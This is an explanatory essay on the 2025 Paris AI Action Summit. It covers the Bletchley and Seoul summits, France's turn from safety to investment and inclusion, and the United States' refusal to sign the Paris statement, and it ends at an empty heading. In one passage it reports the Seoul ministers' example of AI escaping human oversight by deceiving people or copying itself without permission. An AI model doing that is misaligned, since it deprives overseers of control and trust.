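# Could a safety-focused Paris AI summit have kept the United States in AI risk cooperation?

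## What was the Paris summit, and what is disputed about it?

The AI Action Summit met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India as co-chairs. It was the third in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and Seoul in South Korea in May 2024. The first two dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The French government widened the programme to investment, jobs, culture and the environment, and closed the event with a non-binding text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement). According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, including China. The United States and the United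 Kingdom refused.

The American refusal looked like a break because the United States had helped build the cooperation that the summit was supposed to continue. Observers disagree about France's role in the refusal. Some think the new agenda made it easy for the Trump administration to abandon joint work on AI risk, while others think the administration was leaving anyway. Governments had agreed to less before Paris than the publicity of the time suggested, which limits what the administration could have been leaving.

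### Bletchley and Seoul

According to CSIS, the Bletchley summit was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that "frontier" AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They used "frontier" mainly to mean general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They expected the harm to come from deliberate misuse or from failures to keep a system in line with human intent, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

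The governments made modest promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write "respective risk-based policies", which left each country to its own laws. They also resolved to keep cooperating, including through "future international AI Safety Summits". The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group of eleven, without China, met leading AI companies to discuss safety testing. The Bletchley summit also started an international scientific report on AI risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

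The work became more specific at Seoul, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, made voluntary promises on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the time of the summit in France. In it, the company would set risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how it had chosen them and what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

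Each company set its own thresholds, though the text asked that they "align with relevant international agreements" to which the companies' home governments were party. The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to identify thresholds of severe risk together with companies, academics and civil society. Their two examples of AI capabilities that might cross such a threshold were giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-copying without permission. The United States signed the statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

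The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this result generously, announcing that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written only that they planned to collaborate, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Nobody had accepted a threshold, or even a procedure for choosing one. France therefore inherited the task of considering proposals that governments had still to write. This qualifies the criticism that Paris dropped the Seoul agenda, which Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* made in saying that France ignored the earlier promises entirely.

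In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same eleven parties that had discussed testing at Bletchley also declared a "shared ambition" to create an international network for the science of AI safety. They listed work the network might do, such as exchanging tests and data sets, monitoring incidents, and sharing information about what models can do.

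### What the United States had contributed by the end of 2024

The United States had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. During the Bletchley summit, which Vice President Kamala Harris attended, the Biden administration also announced a US AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test advanced models. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, and would work with its British counterpart. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) tied the institute's work to an executive order Biden had signed that week, and a later president could withdraw such an order alone.

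On the day the Seoul summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a plan for a global network of these institutes, which would first meet in the San Francisco area (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The Commerce and State Departments hosted that meeting on 20 November 2024. The network's ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was its first chair.

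NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* illustrates what the cooperation involved in practice. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a first joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucinations", which are claims that a supplied text does not support. Their main lesson was that small differences in how two teams run a test can change the result. The network's members also agreed on qualities that any risk assessment should have, including reproducibility. Governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including $3.8 million from the United States. The members planned a broader joint test before the Paris summit.

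This was useful groundwork, but it did not deal directly with the dangers that ministers had described in Seoul. The administration announced a separate taskforce of US agencies for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. By the end of 2024 the United States was a signatory, a founder and a chair, but it had not accepted any international limit on what its companies could build, and no other government had proposed one.

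### From the award of the summit to the refusal

- 1 November 2023: France agrees to host the next in-person summit, "in a year from now" according to the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). A spokesperson for the French presidency welcomes joint work on the risks of frontier models.
- 21 and 22 May 2024: Governments meet in Seoul. Their texts already call the French meeting the "AI Action Summit", and the expected date is now early 2025.
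- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- 20 November 2024: The outgoing Biden administration launches the institute network.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office, and within days he replaces Biden's AI order with his own.
- 29 January 2025: Bengio and his colleagues publish the first full International AI Safety Report.
- Early February 2025: Transformer publishes a leaked draft of the Paris statement.
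- 10 February 2025: The Paris summit opens.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance addresses the summit, and the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign.

Under the schedule announced at Bletchley, the French summit would have met around November 2024, while Biden was still in office. Instead, it met three weeks after Trump became president. The word "Action" was in the title at least five months before the American election, so France cannot have chosen it in response to Trump's victory.

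### The cover argument and the prior-shift argument

The cover argument is that a summit focused on safety would have made it politically harder for the United States to walk away. In January 2025 the new administration inherited the chair of the institute network, a record of past US signatures, and unfinished work on risk thresholds that was due in Paris. If France had centred the summit on that work, American officials who wanted to get out of it would have had to refuse, in front of their allies and China, a text about keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. They would also have had to explain why they rejected a principle that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already accepted.

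On this view, France spared the Americans embarrassment by offering a text about inclusion and sustainability, which they could turn down for reasons unconnected with catastrophic risk. Wildeford, who worries about such risk, called the statement disappointing in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* and was glad that the United States and Britain had stayed out. Britain's refusal meant that the United States was not alone, and Britain complained that the text did too little on national security.

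The French organisers had already played down AI safety. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risk (the risk that AI could end humanity or permanently wreck its future) as "science fiction", according to Transformer. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations presented security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the official venue. Vance therefore did not contradict his host when he told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. CSIS judged that his administration "clearly agrees" with Macron's move from risk towards opportunity.

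Defenders of the cover argument can also note that, before the summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that a wider scope would draw the summits into broader regulatory disputes, such as those over social media, and make cooperation harder. In Paris, Vance did attack European rules on online content and data protection. The argument requires only that France made it easy for the United States to leave while the new administration was still drawing up its AI plan, not that France changed any American minds.

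Supporters of the prior-shift argument reply that the administration had made its choice before Vance arrived. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) notes that Trump had replaced Biden's order in his first days, with American leadership in AI as the stated aim. An analysis in Worldcrunch noted that the Paris statement was the first international document drafted since Trump's return, and described the refusal as a sign that the United States was "going its own way". If so, the summit was simply the first chance for other governments to see a general change in American diplomacy, and a different agenda would not have changed the American response.

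The reported American objections strengthen this argument. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, writes that the US delegation objected to mentions of existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. A summit centred on safety would have put more about existential risk into the text. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who was scathing about the French, conceded for this reason that they did not deserve all the blame. Vance's remark also supports the argument, since the conference he dismissed, the one with "AI safety" in its title, was Bletchley.

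France's agenda may have been a product of the same political change as the American refusal. DFRLab observed that European Union leaders also came to Paris with competition as their main concern, and Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated "the speed and scale" of the realignment. If that change caused both the agenda and the refusal, the United States would have refused even without France's agenda.

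Both arguments rely on a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if the summit had centred on safety. The cover argument requires that such a summit would have had a better chance of keeping the United States in, while the prior-shift argument requires that it would have made no real difference. That leaves the question of what the United States would have stayed in.

### Three things that "kept in" could mean

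The lightest form of cooperation is signing a declaration. The texts from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris were not binding, so a government's decision to sign could depend on a few phrases. The host had a large say over those phrases, so if France's choices mattered anywhere, they probably mattered here. But whether a government signed is poor evidence of its commitment. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement but continued to run its own safety institute. France signed the ministers' plan in Seoul and then hosted the summit that critics say abandoned it.

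Technical work with other governments can continue while leaders quarrel. Specialists in the institutes compare tests, share findings about models and try to agree on methods, and their work depends on staff, money and a mandate at home. After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh described testing collaborations between Britain and the United States as "ongoing" and noted that the Americans still chaired the institute network. So in mid-February 2025, the United States had rejected the declaration but was still taking part in the technical work. A summit agenda could affect that work only indirectly, by raising or lowering its standing in Washington.

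Accepting shared limits on AI would require far more of governments. They would have to agree on the capabilities or levels of risk at which a developer must act or stop, and then hold their own companies to the agreement. The burden on the United States would be unusually large because so many of the leading developers are American. There was also no such arrangement under Biden for the country to stay in, since the ministers at Seoul had only expressed hope for proposals. A safety-focused summit would have had to create the limits first and then persuade a new administration to accept them.

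A person could consistently believe that better wording would have won an American signature, that the institutes' work would have continued or declined for domestic reasons, whatever France did, and that no summit in February 2025 could have persuaded the United States to accept a common threshold. Ó hÉigeartaigh draws a similar distinction in his advice for the future. He thought American support would be easier to win for narrow work on the security of the most advanced models than for a broad programme, because it would not require burdensome rules across society.

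## Why did France turn the summit from safety to opportunity?

A host has the most influence over a summit early on, when it chooses the title, organisers and subjects. France made nearly all of these choices in the spring and summer of 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so they cannot have been a response to Donald Trump's victory on 5 November. The main exceptions are the investment announcements of February 2025, which came shortly after Trump presented an even larger American plan.

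### Before the election

Anne Bouverot, the engineer and business executive who organised the summit, had just finished advising the French government on how to catch up in AI. She and the economist Philippe Aghion had co-chaired a national AI commission, which gave its report to President Macron in March 2024. He asked her to organise the summit that same month, according to a handbook from AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association.

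At a parliamentary hearing on 26 March, Bouverot listed the seven recommendations she considered most important (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). Six were about strengthening France's own position through training, investment, computing power, the use of personal data, culture and research. The seventh was a diplomatic initiative on the global governance of AI, for which she thought the summit could be an opportunity. Macron had agreed to host the summit before the commission reported, but he entrusted it to Bouverot, who saw it as one part of a national plan.

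The new name was in use by the time of the AI Seoul Summit (2024) two months later, but the Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* still referred to the "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle" (AI safety summit). The order was a routine staffing document that lent the organisers a budget adviser, so the old name probably reflects slow paperwork rather than a dispute about the agenda.

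The next day, Bouverot explained the change on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024). She thought the word "safety" directed attention to risks and kept people from "being on the front foot". After two summits, she added, the hosts also had to show they were "not just meeting to meet".

She already had much of the programme in mind. Heads of state would meet on 11 February, after a day for companies, investors, academics and civil society, and a weekend of events on AI and creative work. Her main goal was an agreement on "public interest AI", which would help poorer countries get computing power, data and practical training. She hoped to work with the US government, but noted that the result of its election was unknown.

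According to AFNU, five contact groups had been working since that summer on AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, now fell largely under trust in AI, alongside more ordinary questions of cybersecurity.

The wider guest list followed from the same plan. Before coming to Washington, Bouverot had met representatives of countries including Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands and India at the United Nations. By December she was aiming for more than 95 heads of state, according to White House Correspondents Insider's *Anne Bouverot Interview “Global Ecosystem of AI Coming Together”* (2024). That target became public after the American election, but France had decided at least five months earlier to look beyond the countries that build advanced models.

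On 24 July 2024, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of frontier AI. Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought France had designed its message of openness and innovation at least partly to oppose the American and British habit of treating AI as a security problem. If he was right, France was distancing itself from the Biden administration, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it chose the agenda to please Trump.

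Bouverot had told an American audience in July that she wanted a different kind of summit, but not everyone had noticed. In September the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, still expected AI summits every six to twelve months to coordinate national systems for testing frontier models. He imagined governments using these summits to develop the safeguards of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

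### After the election

The investment announcements are the part of the French agenda that Trump's return could most plausibly have affected. In his first days in office, he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend about $500 billion over four years on American data centres. The same week, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that supposedly matched American ones at a much lower cost. At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for the European Union. Only €50 billion of it was public money, including €20 billion for very large facilities to train AI models.

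These figures come from a hearing with Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, on 18 March 2025, reproduced in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). Laetitia Saint-Paul, the deputy in the chair, described Stargate and DeepSeek, then presented the European sums as proof that France and Europe were keeping up. The French may well have publicised their total so heavily because of the American one, but they had wanted the investment for much longer. Global Government Forum's *France appoints first AI minister* reports that in May 2024 Macron called AI "an existential battle, on which our ability to create wealth will depend".

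A French deputy did suspect that Trump had influenced the programme. At a hearing on 5 February 2025, Michel Guiniot of the National Rally pointed out that a session on "efficient" AI governance echoed the name of Elon Musk's new department in Washington. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well before the previous fortnight, and not for political reasons, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). That fortnight began only around Trump's inauguration, so her answer leaves open whether the organisers adjusted some titles in November or December. Any such changes would have been small, within themes that dated from the summer.

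### What became of the work from Seoul

Governments and companies had left Seoul with work to finish before the French summit. The most ambitious part was the ministers' plan to develop proposals for risk thresholds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, took on much of the preparation. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*) and later extended the deadline to 1 October. In the same months, researchers surveyed 166 experts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues published the results of the consultation and the survey in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) in August 2025, six months after the summit. They still considered it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

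Thresholds did come up in Paris, where Britain's AI safety institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, civil society, the European Union's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises their discussion, which shows why the ministers' plan was difficult. For failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, American aviation rules allow no more than one per billion flight hours. Regulators of frontier AI have few past incidents to calculate such a limit from, and the same model can serve many purposes. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

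The experts also had trouble connecting different kinds of threshold. Many AI companies ask whether a model has a dangerous capability, which they can test. A government may care more about how likely a disaster is and how many people it would harm. Connecting the two requires modeling how the capability would lead to harm, and developers do this in different ways. The experts did notice that companies mostly worried about the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. The ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals, but the experts finished with questions about how to measure risk, how to build agreement, and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

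France was not solely to blame for this, since many other governments shared the plan and the research was immature. But a host that wanted a decision could have asked ministers to adopt provisional thresholds and commit to revising them. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the summit from the Centre for Future Generations, proposed this on the grounds that imperfect limits would protect the public better than waiting for the science to mature, but the summit adopted no thresholds.

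The sixteen companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks were due to deliver them by the Paris summit. In July 2024, Bouverot opposed any further voluntary commitments but said that the summit "should take stock of what has been agreed". When her interviewer objected that nobody checks voluntary promises, she said she wanted to turn them into technical standards and publish how each company measured up. Yet the programme included no follow-up with the companies, according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The summit could have examined the frameworks with thresholds that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published. This omission is harder to excuse than the missing thresholds, because a review of the companies' work required no scientific advance or treaty, and France's own envoy had suggested it.

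The first full International AI Safety Report was also due. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD had nominated Bengio's advisory panel, according to the French edition, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025). The scientists met their deadline, but Campos and Touzet complain that the summit sidelined them, while banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made much the same argument in her opening keynote, as she recalls in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025).

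"Sidelined" is the judgement of Campos and Touzet, who wanted safety at the centre. The report was published twelve days before the opening, which the organisers could say made it difficult to plan around, but they had known since May that it was coming. It was also the closest thing governments had to a shared account of the science, so it was odd to ask for more science and then give the report so little prominence.

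France still supported AI safety work at home. In the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the government presented a new national institute for the evaluation and security of AI as a way to build public trust. It called the institute a first in Europe, although Britain had had one since 2023. The government was evidently willing to pay for technical work on safety, but it did not want that work to define its summit.

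### France's reasons

France's economic motive was explicit. Aghion told parliament in March 2024 that France was investing a third as much in AI as the United States, relative to the size of its economy. The commission wanted €5 billion of public money a year for five years, whereas earlier plans had provided about €3 billion over eight years. Less than a week before the summit, Bouverot told deputies that it had the clear economic objective of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. She described a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese ones, based on smaller open-source models for specific uses. Anyone can download and adapt such models, and the French company Mistral AI had made its name with them.

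Bouverot also saw a precedent in Choose France, an annual event at Versailles where foreign companies invited by the French state announce investments and meet local start-ups. She spoke of it warmly in July 2024 and said other countries were asking whether the summit could do something similar for them. An event of that kind would have been an awkward place for ministers to negotiate limits on the most dangerous models.

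The second motive, doubt about extreme risks, is difficult to separate from the first. According to Pouget, the commission largely dismissed the dangers of frontier AI as hype in its report and suggested that large companies were using them to justify rules that would keep out competitors. It was particularly suspicious of an American rule requiring providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models, which it saw as an attempt to slow down other countries, spy on their industries and strengthen American dominance. Pouget noted that Washington had placed similar reporting duties on American companies, but that this did not seem to sway the commission.

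France had acted on these suspicions before. He recalled that it had almost blocked the European Union's AI Act when it sought weaker restrictions on powerful models. A country with a few promising AI companies has an obvious interest in believing that warnings from the market leaders are exaggerated. That interest helps explain why the French government held the belief so firmly, though it does not make the belief false.

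Bouverot told parliament in March 2024 that AI carried social and environmental dangers and that France should deal with them early, because it had recognised the harms of social media too late. But she objected to the choice of risks. She asked what a summit on frontier models and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, would mean "for citizens around the world". She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and adapting to climate change.

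Her concern for poorer countries seems to have been sincere, and it led to Current AI. Governments and companies launched this foundation at the summit, with an initial €400 million, to finance open AI tools and projects in the public interest. That was much less than the €2.5 billion over five years that the chair of the 5 February hearing had mentioned. France also launched a coalition to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact. Chappaz told deputies in March that France had invited countries from around the world because a few large companies should not control AI's development.

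Inclusion was also useful to France. Pouget observed that many governments worried most about missing the benefits of AI, so a promise of access would attract them more than a warning about catastrophe. The organisers combined the two aims in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, which called for AI systems that "serve everyone" and "preserve our sovereignty".

### The case for the broader agenda

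Several people who work on AI policy thought the earlier focus on safety was not worth preserving, and they had better arguments than a preference for growth. Critics of France's decision usually assume that the focus was worth preserving.

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University gave the bluntest welcome to the summit's turn away from safety in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). In his account, politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as an elastic term that covered both those fears and more practical dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He considered the extinction scenarios a distraction and hoped governments would now concentrate on the practical dangers. He wanted the safety institutes to continue, and praised the joint British and American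 tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. He regretted that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, because he thought their signatures would have confirmed that the old agenda was over.

MacCarthy's position is coherent, but the French summit did not really follow it. The plan for thresholds covered AI help with chemical or biological weapons, which he regards as a genuine danger, and work on that danger stalled along with the plan. He also exaggerates when he writes that Seoul excluded almost every concern except safety. The ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit had separate sections on innovation and inclusivity, covering small businesses, energy use, linguistic diversity and help for developing countries. South Korea had already removed "safety" from the name of its summit. France could have kept broadening the agenda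 without dropping the follow-up on safety.

Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford offered a different defence in *The Paris AI Summit*. They welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric because it made room for human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work. They wanted more regulation than Vance did, including stronger action against monopolies and better protection for workers, and they doubted that safety was the right heading for all of it. But while they supported France's choice of subjects, they thought the summit was a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach.

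eTrade for all, an online-trade initiative led by the United Nations, republished an analysis that made exactly that claim. On this account, Paris brought clarity by replacing speculation about the distant future with jobs, market concentration, open models and the public good. The analysis is candid about the price. The Paris statement merely "noted" the companies' voluntary safety commitments, a diplomatic phrase that it places just short of ignoring them. Readers who care about those commitments will count this as a loss, and it is a strange way to treat promises that were due at that very summit.

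Opponents answered that safety and innovation were not in conflict. MacCarthy himself quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Rob Reich of Stanford agreed that worries about conscious machines were science fiction, but thought it dangerously short-sighted to neglect safety while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were predicting that transformative AI would arrive soon.

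Reich also thought that DeepSeek's success disproved the idea that safety advocates merely protect large companies. This seems too quick, since DeepSeek succeeded without any international safety rules in its way, which is weak evidence of whether such rules would have kept it out. DeepSeek also arrived too late to explain the French agenda and at most sharpened the tone of the final weeks, although Reich lists it with French ambition and the open-source movement as one of the three forces behind the shift.

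The defenders are right that Bletchley's agenda was narrow and that most countries had other reasons to care about AI, but they do not show that France had to choose between safety and opportunity. Campos and Touzet recommend that future summits have two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and one on AI's public benefits. The Paris programme had room for both, with five themes and nearly a week of events.

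### How long France could have chosen otherwise

No rule prevented France from holding a safety summit, and the texts it had signed at Bletchley and Seoul pointed towards one. The obstacles were Macron's economic plans and the scepticism of the people he consulted. He had the most freedom to choose a safety summit between November 2023 and March 2024, when he could still have kept the old title and appointed an organiser with other priorities. By the end of July, he would have had to overrule his envoy, redirect five working groups and disappoint the countries she had been courting.

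The thresholds had an earlier deadline than the rest of the safety agenda. The OECD began its consultation only in late July and took answers until October. To give ministers a serious proposal in February, France and its partners would probably have needed to start soon after Seoul. By autumn, the most anyone could reasonably have expected was provisional thresholds of the kind the Centre for Future Generations suggested, and even those would have required governments to agree quickly.

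A more modest safety agenda remained possible almost until the summit opened. France could have asked the sixteen companies to present their frameworks to ministers and featured Bengio's report prominently on the first day. Neither step needed American consent, and both fit the summit's existing theme of trust. Trump's victory gave France a reason to reconsider its programme, either to protect the work begun at Seoul or to avoid a quarrel with Washington. But the plan it carried out in February was largely the one Bouverot had described in July.

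## Why did the United States refuse to sign?

European governments were discussing drafts of the Paris statement before Trump took office. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists meetings on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 at which officials from the member states could comment on the text. The European Commission submitted a supposedly final version on 4 February. By the evening of 6 February all the member states had approved it, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

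According to Worldcrunch, diplomats usually work on a summit statement for weeks and leave only a few disputed passages in brackets for the leaders to settle. The Trump administration took office in the middle of that work and had about two weeks to influence the wording before the Europeans settled on it. After that, a serious American demand would have required 27 governments to reopen a text they had just approved.

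### From the leaked draft to the final text

Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a full draft dated 30 January. The draft is almost identical to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). For the final version, the organisers filled in the number of participating countries, numbered the paragraphs and added three footnotes. One footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

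The drafters made only one substantive change to the statement, and they later reversed it. In the 30 January version, the signatories took note of discussions in the international bodies that examine AI governance. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, said instead that they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing governance. The final version restored the earlier wording. Someone evidently preferred it, but the documents do not show who, and if it was the United States, it gained very little from the change.

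The statement had six paragraphs. In the first, the signatories linked the summit to the United Nations' development goals and supported open AI models. In the second, they called for AI based on human rights and for helping developing countries build their own capacity.

The third and longest paragraph began by listing existing work on AI by the United Nations, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20. Six priorities followed: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance. The practical results were a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

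In the fourth paragraph, the signatories asked for a "global reflection" on AI governance that would cover safety alongside sustainable development, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both outlined in an earlier UN General Assembly agreement. The fifth paragraph was about safety. In the sixth, they looked forward to later meetings to follow up on their promises.

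The wording on inclusion was the most conspicuous problem for the new administration, because it was in the title and the administration was campaigning against diversity policies at home. But the drafters mostly used "inclusive" to refer to the participation of poorer countries and groups outside government, and "diversity" to refer to languages and the range of organisations that make and use AI. Only the reference to gender equality came close to the American dispute. The administration could still have disliked the vocabulary, but it would have been objecting to the words more than to any policy.

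The passages on sustainability were similar. Trump had already begun to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement for a second time (Reuters, *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit*, 2025). But the signatories promised nothing about emissions, and the energy observatory would only gather information.

The fourth paragraph was probably the hardest for the United States to accept on substance. By signing, it would have backed two new UN initiatives just as, according to Worldcrunch, it was leaving the World Health Organization and boycotting the UN Human Rights Council. The sixth paragraph was a smaller irritant because the signatories looked forward to meetings that included the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai.

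### What the statement contained about severe risks

The paragraph on safety was three sentences long and did not improve between the leak and the summit. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

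That was the only risk they singled out in the paragraph, roughly meaning the spread of false or manipulated information. The statement contained nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, or the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on in Seoul. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI safety institute, complained to Transformer that the draft also had nothing concrete on technical research or testing by governments.

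The safety paragraph left out the dangers on which the United States had led international work in 2023 and 2024, and kept misinformation, which the new administration did not want governments to police. This was a poor choice if the aim was to win an American signature. In his speech, Vance attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation" as censorship.

### Who signed

The French presidency's first list of signatories, dated 11 February, has 58 entries for states, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57 states, including 27 members of the European Union. The list also includes international organisations, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), published two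 days after the summit, gives 61, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. A few late signatures would explain most of the difference.

Eight of the ten founding members of the institute network signed, including Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore. The United States and Britain refused. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, considered them the two countries with the strongest technical expertise on AI security.

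### What American officials said, and what others said for them

Everything known about the American reasons for not signing is second-hand. The White House did not respond when Reuters asked about the statement before the summit, and Vance did not mention it in his speech. The BBC, the Financial Times and The Times quoted British officials on Britain's reasons, but none quoted an American official on the American ones.

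The best evidence comes from people who followed the negotiations. According to the Times article copied in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, the United States opposed the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed to remove it. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times, in an article copied in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, that language about multilateralism had deterred the Americans. The article points to the declaration's priority of reinforcing international cooperation on governance. The two accounts are compatible, and CSIS combined them in its summary of the American position.

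Torchio lists three objections: to mentions of existential risk, environmental impacts and the United Nations. These objections matter more for the question of safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that The Times reported them on the first day of the summit as an American condition for the statement.

If the United States did set this condition, France ignored most of it, since the final text referred several times to the United Nations and the environment. The final text didn't mention existential risk, but that was already missing on 30 January. The new administration could have asked for its removal in its first ten days in office, but more likely the French never included it, given that the summit's chief organiser had dismissed the idea as science fiction.

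Of the reported objections, only the one about existential risk would obviously have applied to a text centred on safety. It is also the least well supported. The Times article about the refusal itself mentions inclusion, sustainability and international frameworks, but not existential risk. Governments could also discuss terrorists with biological weapons without using that phrase, and at Bletchley they had used "catastrophic" instead.

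PYMNTS reported another explanation from a source close to the organisers, who said the American abstention was expected because the country resisted strict regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which contained no regulation. Reuters had reported three days before the refusal that new rules were not on the summit's agenda. The source may have been describing the administration's general attitude.

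Commentators offered further explanations, which are inferences and not reports. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that people "widely speculated" about the language on diversity and inclusivity. Fortune reported the stronger view that the wording on inclusion had ensured an American refusal. Worldcrunch's analyst disagreed and thought the real obstacle was the administration's worldview, with the wording only a symptom. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, explained the refusal by quoting Vance's complaints about regulation and censorship, though Vance had not given them as reasons for refusing the statement.

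Fortune and Worldcrunch disagree about why the United States refused, and the answer affects what France could have done about it. If the vocabulary was decisive, France could easily have removed the obstacle by editing the text. If the administration disliked multilateral commitments in general, France would also have had to remove the United Nations from the text, and many other signatories might then have lost interest. The official who was present for the talks supports the second explanation, and The Times gives some support to both. The wording on inclusion may well have been enough for a refusal, but nobody has shown that the United States would have signed without it.

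### When people began to expect a refusal

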